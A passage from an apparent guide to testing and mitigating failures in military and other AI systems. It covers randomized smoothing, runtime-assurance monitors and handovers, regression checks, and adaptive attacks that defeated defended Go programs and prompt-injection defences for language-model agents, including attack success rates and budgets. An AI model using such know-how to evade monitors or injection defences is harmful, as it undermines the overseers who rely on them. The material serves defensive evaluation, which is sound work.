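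The two-class case is the easiest to follow. An attacker who changes the image by a distance d shifts every noisy copy by d. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is perpendicular to the shift, and the probability of the original label falls to Phi(PhiInv(pA) − d/s), where Phi is the normal distribution function. With the numbers above, a change of 1.0 lowers this probability from 99 to 63 per cent, so "truck" is still the majority label. The guarantee ends at a change of 1.16, where the probability reaches 50 per cent.

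Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the system estimates them by counting votes, and a large radius takes many votes. If every copy gets the same label, s is 0.5 and the team wants 99.9 per cent confidence, then 100 copies certify a radius of 0.75, 1,000 copies certify 1.23 and 100,000 copies certify 1.91. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *RRISE* that Cohen and colleagues needed about 110 seconds per image on one graphics processor. At that speed, one second of drone video at 30 frames a second would take 55 minutes to certify.

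Newer methods are much faster. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the result of the vote in a single pass, then subtract a safety margin calculated from held-out images. On their benchmarks, the share of images certified stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the share certified by repeated voting. The margin is valid only if the images in service come from the same source as the held-out ones, which may not be true when a system meets something new. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, instead approximate how the noise would spread through the network, and report speeds up to 494 times higher on small computers of the kind a drone might carry. Their method also avoids the need to train the model on noisy images. Ordinary smoothing gives poor guarantees without that training, which usually reduces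 accuracy somewhat.

That loss was severe in the original ImageNet experiments. At a radius of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 37 per cent of images, and the smoothed model got 57 per cent right with no attack. At a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12 and 44 per cent.

A radius of 1.0 also covers only small changes to an image. Within it, an attacker can change 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 values, and raising each of them by one level is a change of about 1.52, which exceeds even the radius of 1.16. The model's answer would probably stay the same, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Low sun, fog or a net over a truck changes the image far more. Smoothing can also certify a wrong answer, as it does if the model labels a truck "rock" in nearly every noisy copy of the image.

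Some certified defences address other kinds of change. The National Academies cite work that guarantees a classifier's answer will stay the same under any alteration within one patch of limited size, which is closer to the case of a sticker on a vehicle. The committee thought certified methods were improving but were still restrictive and often needed a lot of computation.

### Runtime assurance

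Engineers can limit the harm a learned component does instead of making it more reliable. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches the system and hands control to a simple, verified backup when the system is about to cross a limit.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case in which the unreliable component was the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn in an F-16, which then dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was still shouting "two recover" over the radio when the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a test team had flown 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the production flight tests. Lockheed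 Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves in service, involving 13 pilots.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a violation. Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary. It flies at 20 metres per second, brakes at 4 metres per second squared and takes half a second to switch controllers. It covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and 50 metres while braking (20² / (2 × 4)), so the monitor must act at least 60 metres from the boundary. At 30 metres per second, the distance is 127.5 metres. A monitor that always switches at 80 metres would therefore pass every test at the lower speed and fail at the higher one.

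Some designs replace the main controller's command completely, while others alter it as little as possible. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses an aircraft whose filter passes on the neural network's command if it is safe and otherwise substitutes the nearest safe one. A safety pilot can also take over.

The monitor is especially useful against novel threats because it works without a diagnosis of why the main controller is misbehaving. It triggers the same recovery whether a planted backdoor, an unfamiliar cloud or a programming mistake sends the aircraft towards the ground. Engineers also do not have to verify the backup again each time they retrain the model. The US Air Force has flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, with machine learning in control. The aircraft's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200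 limits. The Air Current reports that this core system stayed unchanged when engineers upgraded the aircraft to carry learned models. Safety pilots on board could also disengage the AI, but never had to during its dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

Runtime assurance works less well for perception. Engineers can write a simple, verifiable rule for stopping a drone from flying into the ground, but nobody has one for recognising a truck. The fallback for a vehicle detector is more likely to be a thermal camera or a person watching the raw video, and neither is guaranteed to work.

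### What can go wrong in the handover

In July 2023 the US Air Force flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, using agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulation to control it. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the safety arrangements and a hazard analysis the team carried out before the flight. The analysts assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protections around it would be enough.

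Command limiters clipped the agent's roll, acceleration and throttle commands to permitted ranges. If the aircraft exceeded a speed or altitude limit, the flight computer disabled the agent, levelled the wings and nose, held the speed and gave control to a remote pilot, who could also disable the agent at any time. The analysis found three weaknesses:

- The limiters checked each command separately and kept no history. Two permitted commands could be unsafe together, and a series of permitted commands could make the aircraft swing more and more widely.
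- Testers could not easily adjust the limits that disabled the agent, so they could not try out the mechanism without flying the aircraft to its real limits. With adjustable limits, they could have set a false floor at a safe height and tested there.
- The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on without the agent being in control.

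The test team could compensate with extra procedures, but Bowers and Thomas call that "heavy handed" and recommend doing the analysis during design, when engineers can still change the system. They judge the protections effective but imperfect.

A handover can also fail when both sides act sensibly on different information. In another example from Bowers and Thomas, an automatic controller infers from the aircraft's sideways drift that the crosswind is too strong, and aborts a landing despite low fuel. The remote operator, who has a ground report that the wind is acceptable, expects the aircraft to land and gets no warning of the abort. By the time the operator orders a landing, the aircraft may not have enough fuel.

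The backup may be the wrong response. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified the collision and pulled the car over. A recovery manoeuvre may also depend on assumptions that no longer hold. For example, ice on the wings can make an aircraft climb more slowly than the monitor predicts. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee derived from a model of the aircraft becomes invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model.

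Returning control to the main controller needs as much care as taking it away. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional design in which the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. The paper presents a version that can switch back and uses the episode to retrain the main controller. If the system switches back too readily, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds. An opponent who learns what sets off the monitor can also trigger it on purpose and end every mission without damaging anything.

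The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to check that control switches to the backup and back again in time, and that the backup performs the mission adequately. If the backup is a person, it also wants them to check that fatigue or slow reactions don't prevent this. It warns that runtime assurance can make a failure harder to diagnose, because more parts could have caused it.

### A worked choice for a detector that fails in low sun

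For example, the vehicle-spotting drone's failure to detect parked trucks in weak light spoils about 20 of the unit's 1,000 missions a year. Suppose the failure occurs when the sun is less than 20 degrees above the horizon. The unit flies 200 missions a year with the sun that low, spread evenly over the months, and 50 of those pass a parked truck.

The unit could ground the drone in low sun. It could then reschedule 150 of the 200 missions for later in the day but would lose the other 50. Or it could keep flying and have a second operator watch the raw video whenever the sun is low. Suppose that in trials this leaves a truck unnoticed in 20 per cent of cases, or 10 missions a year.

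Retraining with low-sun images would take four months. Suppose it cuts the miss rate in low sun from 40 to 10 per cent, leaving 5 missions a year with a missed truck, but makes the detector miss trucks in one more daylight mission out of every 100. If 400 daylight missions a year pass a parked truck, that adds 4, for a total of 9.

| Plan | Missions spoiled in the first year | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
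| Change nothing | 20 | None |
| Retrain, with no limit in the meantime | 13 | Retraining |
| Ground the drone in low sun all year | 0 | 50 lost missions |
| Ground it in low sun until retraining ends | 6 | Retraining, 17 lost missions |
| Add a second operator all year | 10 | 200 extra shifts |
| Add a second operator until retraining ends | 9 | Retraining, 67 extra shifts |

The operating limit is the best immediate response because the unit can apply it the same day, without knowing the cause. It is a poor permanent fix because an opponent can learn when the drone never flies.

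Whether retraining is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it worsens detection in daylight. It saves 15 missions in low sun, so if it spoiled more than 15 of the 400 daylight missions (3.75 per cent), the unit would miss more trucks than before. Adversarial training would be a bad choice here because it usually reduces ordinary accuracy by about that much or more, and it is designed for faint changes to a few pixels, unlike those caused by low sun. If flights under thick cloud have shown that the detector relies on hard shadows, a limit based only on the height of the sun is too narrow.

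Software can enforce the limit by calculating the sun's height from the date, time and position. When the sun is too low, the software should switch off the labels and tell the operator clearly that the detector is off, because an unlabelled screen otherwise looks like an empty road. Testers can check this at midday by giving the software a false time.

For a unit that makes maps, the second operator is probably the better interim measure. If the drone checks a road for a convoy, grounding the drone is safer, but only if the convoy also waits, because otherwise it would travel without reconnaissance.

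## Verifying that the mitigation works

Rerunning the failed case proves little about whether a learned component has been fixed. Suppose developers retrain the vehicle-spotting drone's detector on images that include the truck it missed at dusk. The detector would pass the rerun whether it had learned to recognise trucks in weak light or had only memorised that truck against that hillside.

The system can also pass a retest by luck. The old detector missed 40 per cent of parked trucks in low sun, so even without a fix it would have found a similar truck on a new flight six times out of ten.

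### Six checks

Testers can work through six checks, ordered roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. The original failure. Replay the recorded event and fly it again, with the old version as well as the new one.
2. Fresh variants of it. Use cases that share the suspected cause but that the developers have never seen.
3. Everything that worked before. Run both versions on the same large set of cases and compare them one by one.
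4. An adaptive attack. Tell attackers how the mitigation works and let them design an attack around it. For an environmental failure, run the search algorithm again from the beginning on the new version.
5. Kinds of attack withheld from the developers.
6. The whole system with its operators.

If the old version passes the first check, the rerun no longer reproduces the failure, and the new version's pass means little.

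A version that fails any check goes back to the engineers. Their next version has to start again from the first check, because retraining that corrects one problem can bring back another. Few programmes could do this if people had to run every test. The Department of Defense tells testers to automate functional, regression, performance and security tests as far as possible. Its test plans must also state how often developers train the model and which regression tests follow.

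### Fresh variants of the failure

A good set of variants keeps the suspected cause and changes everything else. For the drone, the sun stays below 20 degrees while trucks, places and camera angles vary. Fifty frames from one flight are closer to one variant than to fifty, because they show the same truck in the same light. Testers should collect the variants after the developers have frozen the new version, or store them where the developers cannot access them.

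Suppose the retrained detector finds the truck in every frame of the original recording but misses a truck on 5 of 50 separate low-sun flights. Its miss rate on those flights is 10 per cent, clearly better than 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 22 per cent. If it had missed 18 of the 50, its perfect score on the original recording would suggest that it had memorised that recording.

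Testers can use the diagnosis to choose harder variants, such as flights under thick cloud if the old detector relied on sharp shadows. A detector retrained only on dusk images may learn another cue that works at dusk, such as orange light, and still fail under cloud.

### Comparing the old and new versions case by case

Suppose testers keep a set of 1,000 varied cases. The old detector is right on 900 of them and the retrained one on 920. The totals suggest that the new version fixed 20 cases, but a case-by-case comparison gives a different picture:

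| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Retraining fixed 60 cases and broke 40. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and define the negative flip rate as:

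negative flip rate = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

Here the rate is 40/1,000, or 4 per cent. The denominator is all cases, not only those the old version got right.

Testers can use a paired test, known as McNemar's test, to judge whether the net gain of 20 could be chance. The 900 cases on which both versions were right or both were wrong say nothing about which is better, so the test ignores them. If neither version were better overall, each of the other 100 would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40, in either direction, is 5.7 per cent. A common approximation gives much the same answer:

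z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2

A z of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 4.6 per cent. The two results fall on either side of the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the evidence for an overall improvement is borderline, and a decision should not depend on which formula the analyst chose. Treating the totals as results from two unrelated sets of cases would give about 12 per cent, because that calculation ignores the pairing.

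The total number of flips matters, as well as the difference between the numbers of cases fixed and broken. If retraining had fixed 25 cases and broken 5, the new version would again have scored 920, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.03 per cent of the time.

### Reading the negative flips

A significance test concerns only the average, so someone still has to read the 40 broken cases. If they are scattered across vehicle types and places, they may be ordinary effects of retraining. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of the images, yet their results differed on 10.4 per cent. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2 per cent with no improvement in accuracy.

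Breaks that cluster in one kind of case are more worrying. Suppose the 1,000 cases include ten fuel tankers, and the old detector found all ten but the new one misses eight. If the 40 breaks had fallen at random among the 900 cases that used to work, the new detector would have missed fewer than one tanker on average. It has almost certainly become worse at finding tankers, even though it finds more vehicles overall. A unit whose job is to find tankers should reject the new version.

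Testers should also judge how serious each broken case is. Calling a truck a car may not matter, while reporting an occupied road as empty could get people killed. A few of the 40 may be labeling mistakes in the test set. If the detector's output varies between runs, testers should run the old version twice on the same cases and count the flips, because at least some of the flips between the old and new versions will come from this variation.

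Developers can train a model to avoid negative flips. Yan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old model had classified correctly. In one experiment this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work on language models that set a maximum negative flip rate as a condition of the update. But a low rate is not enough, since a developer could reach zero by leaving the old model unchanged.

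### Adaptive attacks on defended Go programs

A mitigation may stop the attack that prompted it and still fail against a slightly different one. The board game Go is useful for studying this because it favours the defender. The best programs play far better than any human, and an opponent can only make legal moves. Even so, researchers trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97 per cent of games. The attacker led KataGo to form a ring of stones and overlook that the ring was about to be captured, a mistake human players easily learn to avoid.

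*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had already begun using hand-written examples of the trap as starting positions in a small share of the program's practice games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the old design caused the weakness.

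Both kinds of extra training worked against known attacks. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, and the program given nine rounds of training lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against. The researchers then trained new attackers against frozen copies of the defended programs. These attackers could query a program's network but not see its parameters.

| Defence | New attacker's method | Program's search per move | Games the attacker won |
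|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | A different trap | 512 steps | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | A variant of the ring | 4,096 steps | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | A larger ring | 65,536 steps | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | A variant of the ring | 512 steps | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Another variant of the ring | 65,536 steps | 42% |
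| Different network design | A variant of the ring | 65,536 steps | 78% |

A program plays better when it searches more before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 steps. The win rates mean little without the search setting, because the attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps won only 4 per cent at 4,096. A tester who had tried only that attacker might have concluded that more search solved the problem, but a different attacker still won 42 per cent at 65,536 steps.

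The new attacks also took little computing to train. Training the attacker that won 91 per cent of games took about 6 per cent of the computing used to train its target, and the one that won 81 per cent took less than 5 per cent. Most of the attacks used the same basic trap as before. A human would see the rings as minor variations, but the defended programs had not learned what they had in common.

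These attackers had unlimited practice against an exact copy of their target, which an opponent of a well-guarded military system may not get. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and they suggest that training on a much larger collection of attacks might produce a robust Go program. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

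### Adaptive attacks on defences for language models

Much the same happened to defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. In tests on software agents, two defences that change only the prompt let through as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks but over 95 per cent of adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, the rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. One of the better defences, a detector, still let through 71 per cent of adaptive attacks.

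An automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time against a defence that relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works, and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker did know. The automated search broke 69 per cent of a selected set of scenarios and defences, while the participants in a public competition with over 500 entrants together broke all of them.

The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so they set no tight limit on computing power and chose the attack most likely to work. Their success rates therefore do not estimate how often ordinary attackers would succeed. They do show that a good score on a fixed list of attacks is almost no evidence of how well a defence will withstand an attacker who has studied it.

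Newer studies also found that adaptive attacks get past defences, though less often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that did well against fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive ones, but it used a small model and 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) tested much stronger models. The most resistant, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66 per cent at the largest budget.

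An attack success rate should therefore be reported with the attacker's budget. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of the older Claude Opus 4.5 in which attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to work, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded about 99 per cent of the time. Some targets evidently resist repeated attempts better than others, but a programme that published only the 4.7 per cent would badly understate the risk from a patient attacker.

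### Defences that held up in 2026

Two studies from 2026 found defences that survived an adaptive attack. Both defences enforce a rule outside the model, so manipulating the model is not enough to defeat them.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had a second model try to extract them, learning from each failure. Defences that relied on wording or on screening the user's message all failed when used alone, the weakest after 39 rounds of ten attacks and the strongest after 277. None had failed completely after 25 rounds, so a test of 250 attacks would have made them all look much safer than they were.

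The defence that held was a filter that blocks any reply containing text from the instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. The test partly guaranteed this result, because the scoring program looked for exact copies of the secrets and long passages of the instructions, which is roughly what the filter blocks. A reply that spelled a secret backwards could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Several of the researchers also work for a company that sells tools for checking such defences. The result is good evidence that a simple filter stops verbatim copying, but little evidence that it stops secrets from leaking in altered form.

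Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permitted ones. They wrote an attack meant to make Progent's own language model expand that list. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
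| Attack success, office tasks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average share of user tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. A real attacker who knew this would use the standard attack, so 4.2 per cent is the fairer figure for the defended system. The researchers acknowledge their attack may have been weak. They tried one hand-written design on one small model. Their company also builds security tools for agents.

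In workplace chat, Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 47.5 to 20.8 per cent, and an agent that does less may give attackers fewer openings. The banking result is more convincing because successful attacks fell tenfold while the agent completed as many tasks as before. The office tasks don't show whether Progent works, since no attack succeeded there even without it. Testers should always first confirm that the attack succeeds on the unprotected system.

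These conditions limit how far the results apply to other systems. An engineer can list the secrets a reply must not contain or the payments an agent may make, but has no such rule for recognising a truck. Runtime assurance has the same limitation.

### Kinds of attack withheld from the developers

Adaptive attackers concentrate on the specific mitigation they face. Testers also need to know whether developers have made the system more resistant in general or only trained it against the attacks they knew about. Testers can find out by keeping some kinds of attack secret from the developers until the new version is ready, then using them against it.

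Research on image classifiers established the value of this some years ago. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a paper they later revised and enlarged, assembled 19 ways to alter an image and used eight in their main test, including artificial snow, warping and coloured shapes. Developers who wanted to use the test were not to train on any of these. The results for one standard classifier, ResNet-50, were poor:

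| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on the eight withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial, small change to every pixel | 54.5% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial, limited total change | 56.1% | 13.9% |

The model in the second row correctly classified 38.9 per cent of images under an attack of the kind it had trained against. A developer who tested only that kind would have overestimated the model's resistance to the eight withheld kinds almost fourfold. The same test would have underestimated a newer classifier with no adversarial training, which scored zero on that attack but 19.2 per cent on the withheld kinds.

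Training harder against a known attack can make a system more vulnerable to other attacks. In the first version of the study, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to resist larger and larger changes to each pixel. Between a moderate setting and the highest one, the score against that attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the average score against six kinds of attack withheld from training fell from 42.3 to 31.8. (On this scale, 100 is roughly what a model achieves after training against the attack in question.) Testing against only the known attack would have shown the improvement and missed the decline.

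Modern vision models do better than these, and the attacks altered digital files instead of real scenes, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful. For the drone, the red team might have four ways to hide a truck: nets, painted patterns, a decoy that draws the operator's attention, and a lamp that dazzles the camera. It could tell the developers about the nets and patterns and keep the decoy and lamp for the final test. Withholding only a few examples of a known kind, such as individual painted patterns, would be a much weaker test, as it is when testing a monitor.

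If the system is already in service, withholding an attack from the developers leaves crews exposed to a weakness that the testers know about. Testers should therefore tell the unit at once if an operating limit or a change of procedure would protect it, and give the developers the details as soon as the test is over. The testers then need new kinds of attack for the next version. Because the red team thought of the withheld attacks, a system's success against them is only indirect evidence of how it would handle attacks that nobody has imagined.

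### The whole system with its operators

A retrained model can pass every test on a desktop computer and still fail on the aircraft. Engineers often compress a model or convert it to another format to fit the onboard processor, and the Department of Defense wants testers to consider the effects. A larger detector may also take longer to process each image, so the label appears after the truck has left the screen. The final check should use the exact files and hardware that will go into service.

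Operators may also behave differently once they hear that engineers have fixed a problem. Suppose the old detector missed 40 per cent of trucks in low sun. Crews knew it was poor in those conditions, so they watched the raw video carefully and found half of the missed trucks, leaving 20 per cent unnoticed. The retrained detector misses 10 per cent, so equally careful crews would leave only 5 per cent unnoticed. But if crews now trust the labels and find just one in ten of the missed trucks, 9 per cent will go unnoticed. That is still an improvement, but the share of unnoticed trucks falls by 11 percentage points instead of the 15 expected if crews had stayed as careful.

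The Department of Defense asks testers to evaluate how well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. After a mitigation, testers should repeat that evaluation with crews who have had the normal briefing on the new version, including anything it says about the fix. They should include some crews that have used the old version and some that are new to the system, because only the experienced crews have habits to unlearn.

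The same check applies when the mitigation is a procedure or an operating limit. If the software switches the labels off in low sun, testers should see whether operators notice, whether they know what to do next, and whether anyone has found a way to switch the labels back on.

### How a withheld test set wears out

Testers keep the independent test dataset away from developers, but developers learn something about it from every result testers announce. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and testers run them all on the same 1,000 cases. Chance alone will make some versions score higher than others. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 91.8 per cent on average, and programme staff who picked it would think accuracy had improved by nearly two points. Real versions share many of their errors, so the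 effect is usually smaller, but it grows with every submission.

Detailed feedback uses up the withheld test cases faster. Engineers cannot fix a failure without knowing what it was, so testers eventually have to show them some of the failed cases. Testers should then move those cases permanently from the withheld set to the regression set. The cases remain useful for checking that an old failure has not returned, but they no longer measure how the model handles something new.

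The Department of Defense requires programme managers to appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the test datasets, and its manual suggests enlarging the independent test dataset over time. Testers can also keep the tests reliable for longer by dividing new data into sealed batches and opening one for each major decision. Between decisions, they can report whether a version passed but withhold its exact score.

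Testers can measure how much repeated use has inflated scores on an old batch by running the current version on that batch and a fresh one. If it is right on 95 per cent of 1,000 old cases and 90 per cent of 1,000 new ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the new batch may be harder. Testers can check this by running both batches through a model built before the old batch came into use. If that model scores about the same on both, the five-point gap probably comes from repeated use.

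Red teams also become less effective with reuse, because members return to the methods that worked last time and developers learn what to expect. A new team brings different habits. It should get a full description of the mitigation at the start, but the previous team's list of attacks only after a week or so, because seeing the list earlier might limit what it tries. It can then try to improve on the list. *The Attacker Moves Second* similarly warns developers not to treat the paper's automated attacks as a target, since a defence that beats them may still fail against others.

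### Rapid retesting on the X-62A

The team behind the US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16 that learned agents have flown in mock dogfights, changed and retested its software unusually quickly. DARPA, which ran the dogfighting programme, reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The first flights with learned agents differed from the simulator in some ways, and the team could correct the software and fly again without waiting for a new phase of testing.

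The aircraft's separate safety limits and the pilots on board probably made this pace acceptable. The team could fly an agent it did not yet fully trust because a bad command would lead to a handover, not necessarily a crash. A programme without these safeguards would need much more ground testing after each change.

Frequent changes also make it harder to combine results across flights. If a team keeps changing the agent over 21 flights, only one or two of those flights may test the final version, rather than all 21. Safety pilots never disengaged the AI during the dogfights, which is therefore encouraging about how the team prepared each version but much weaker evidence about any single agent. A programme that changes its agent this often should freeze the final version and fly a full set of tests on that version alone.

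### Deciding whether a threat is fixed

Once the checks are complete, testers can give one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Fixed | The mitigation removes the route to the failure, or the new version meets its required failure rate on fresh variants. Informed attackers with a realistic budget find no way round it, no negative flip is unacceptable, and the whole system passes with its operators |
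| Reduced | The failure rate on fresh cases has fallen by more than chance would explain, and testers can state what remains |
| Not shown | The new version has passed only the original case or known attacks, the tests were too few or too weak, or the old version passed them too |

Every verdict should include the version tested, the test conditions, and the attackers' access and effort. A run of successful tests can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, so "fixed" does not mean that the rate is zero.

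Removing a route is usually the easiest way to justify a rating of "fixed". If the fix is to stop an agent from sending email, testers need to check that the permission is gone and that no other tool can send a message. Retraining seldom justifies a rating better than "reduced". The drone's detector now misses about 10 per cent of trucks in low sun, down from 40, but an opponent who parks at dusk will still escape notice fairly often. Its results on tankers may be a reason to reject the new version.

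The same mitigation can need different verdicts for different threats. The output filter tested by Deep and colleagues is "fixed" for verbatim copies of a secret and "not shown" for disguised ones. Progent is "reduced" against the standard attack and "not shown" against a stronger adaptive one. KataGo's extra training would be "fixed" for the original attacker but not for the trap itself, since new versions of the trap still won more than half of their games.

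"Not shown" means only that the tests have not settled whether the mitigation works. Programme managers may misread it as "probably fine" when a deadline is near, or as "useless" when they dislike the cost. The unit can install the new detector and keep its low-sun limit in force until tests settle the question.

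## Estimating what remains undiscovered and deciding when to stop

Testers who have reached a verdict on every known threat still have to decide whether to look for more. They cannot count unseen failures, but they can estimate how often such failures are likely to occur. These estimates depend on assumptions that operational tests often violate.

### What a run of successes proves

If a system fails with probability p in each independent run, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, the expression behind the rare-fault formula. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with n clean runs, testers set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

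p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1 per cent. One failure in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing every run. It does not mean that this system has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit.

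Like the rare-fault formula, the calculation assumes that the runs are independent, representative and all on a single version, and that testers notice every failure. It also assumes that testers chose the number of runs in advance. A team that restarts its count after each failure, without fixing anything, will eventually get 300 clean runs in a row from almost any system. If the system fails in 1 per cent of runs, this would take about 1,900 runs on average.

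### Why road testing cannot prove a low death rate in advance

In 2013 Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drove. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they were no worse. The vehicles would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing 3 by the human rate. It would take about 5 billion miles, with some deaths along the way, to show with the same confidence that the vehicles were 20 per cent better than human drivers.

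At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles (Fortune, 2016). By September 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). That is close to RAND's figure, but RAND's calculation assumes that the vehicle and its conditions stay the same, and developers update their software as they go. A single death would also raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo drove most of these miles while running a service, so the evidence came too late to support the decision to start one.

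Road testing is much more informative about common failures. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, enough to place its long-run rate between roughly 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles. Deaths are much rarer, so estimating their rate takes many more miles.

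### Estimating unseen kinds of failure from rare ones

Once failures begin to appear, testers also want to know how many kinds they have yet to see. If most of the known kinds have occurred many times, testers have probably seen almost all of them, but if most have occurred only once, many other kinds probably haven't appeared yet.

Suppose 1,000 representative runs of the vehicle-spotting drone reveal 12 kinds of failure. Seven occurred once, two occurred twice and three occurred more often. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is:

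chance that the next run shows a new kind ≈ (kinds seen once) / (runs) = 7/1,000 = 0.7%

This works because any one of the 1,000 runs could have come last. That run would have revealed a new kind of failure only if the kind appeared in none of the other 999, and exactly seven runs meet that condition. The next run therefore has about a 0.7 per cent chance of revealing a new kind, so testers can expect one about every 143 runs, or 48 hours of flying at 20 minutes a run.

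The Chao1 estimate gives a minimum for the number of unseen kinds. With f1 kinds seen once and f2 seen twice in n runs, it is:

unseen kinds ≈ ((n − 1)/n) × f1² / (2 × f2) = 0.999 × 49/4 ≈ 12

So at least as many kinds remain undiscovered as the testers have found. The formula is exact on average if all the rare kinds are equally likely. If each would occur m times on average in a test of this length, the numbers of kinds seen zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : m : m²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first, which is the number of undiscovered kinds. If some kinds are much rarer than others, more kinds remain undiscovered than the formula suggests.

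Small counts make Chao1 unstable. The estimate of 12 would have been 6 if one of the seven kinds seen once had occurred a second time, and 32 if one of the two kinds seen twice had occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate would have changed only to 0.6 per cent in the first case and 0.8 per cent in the second.

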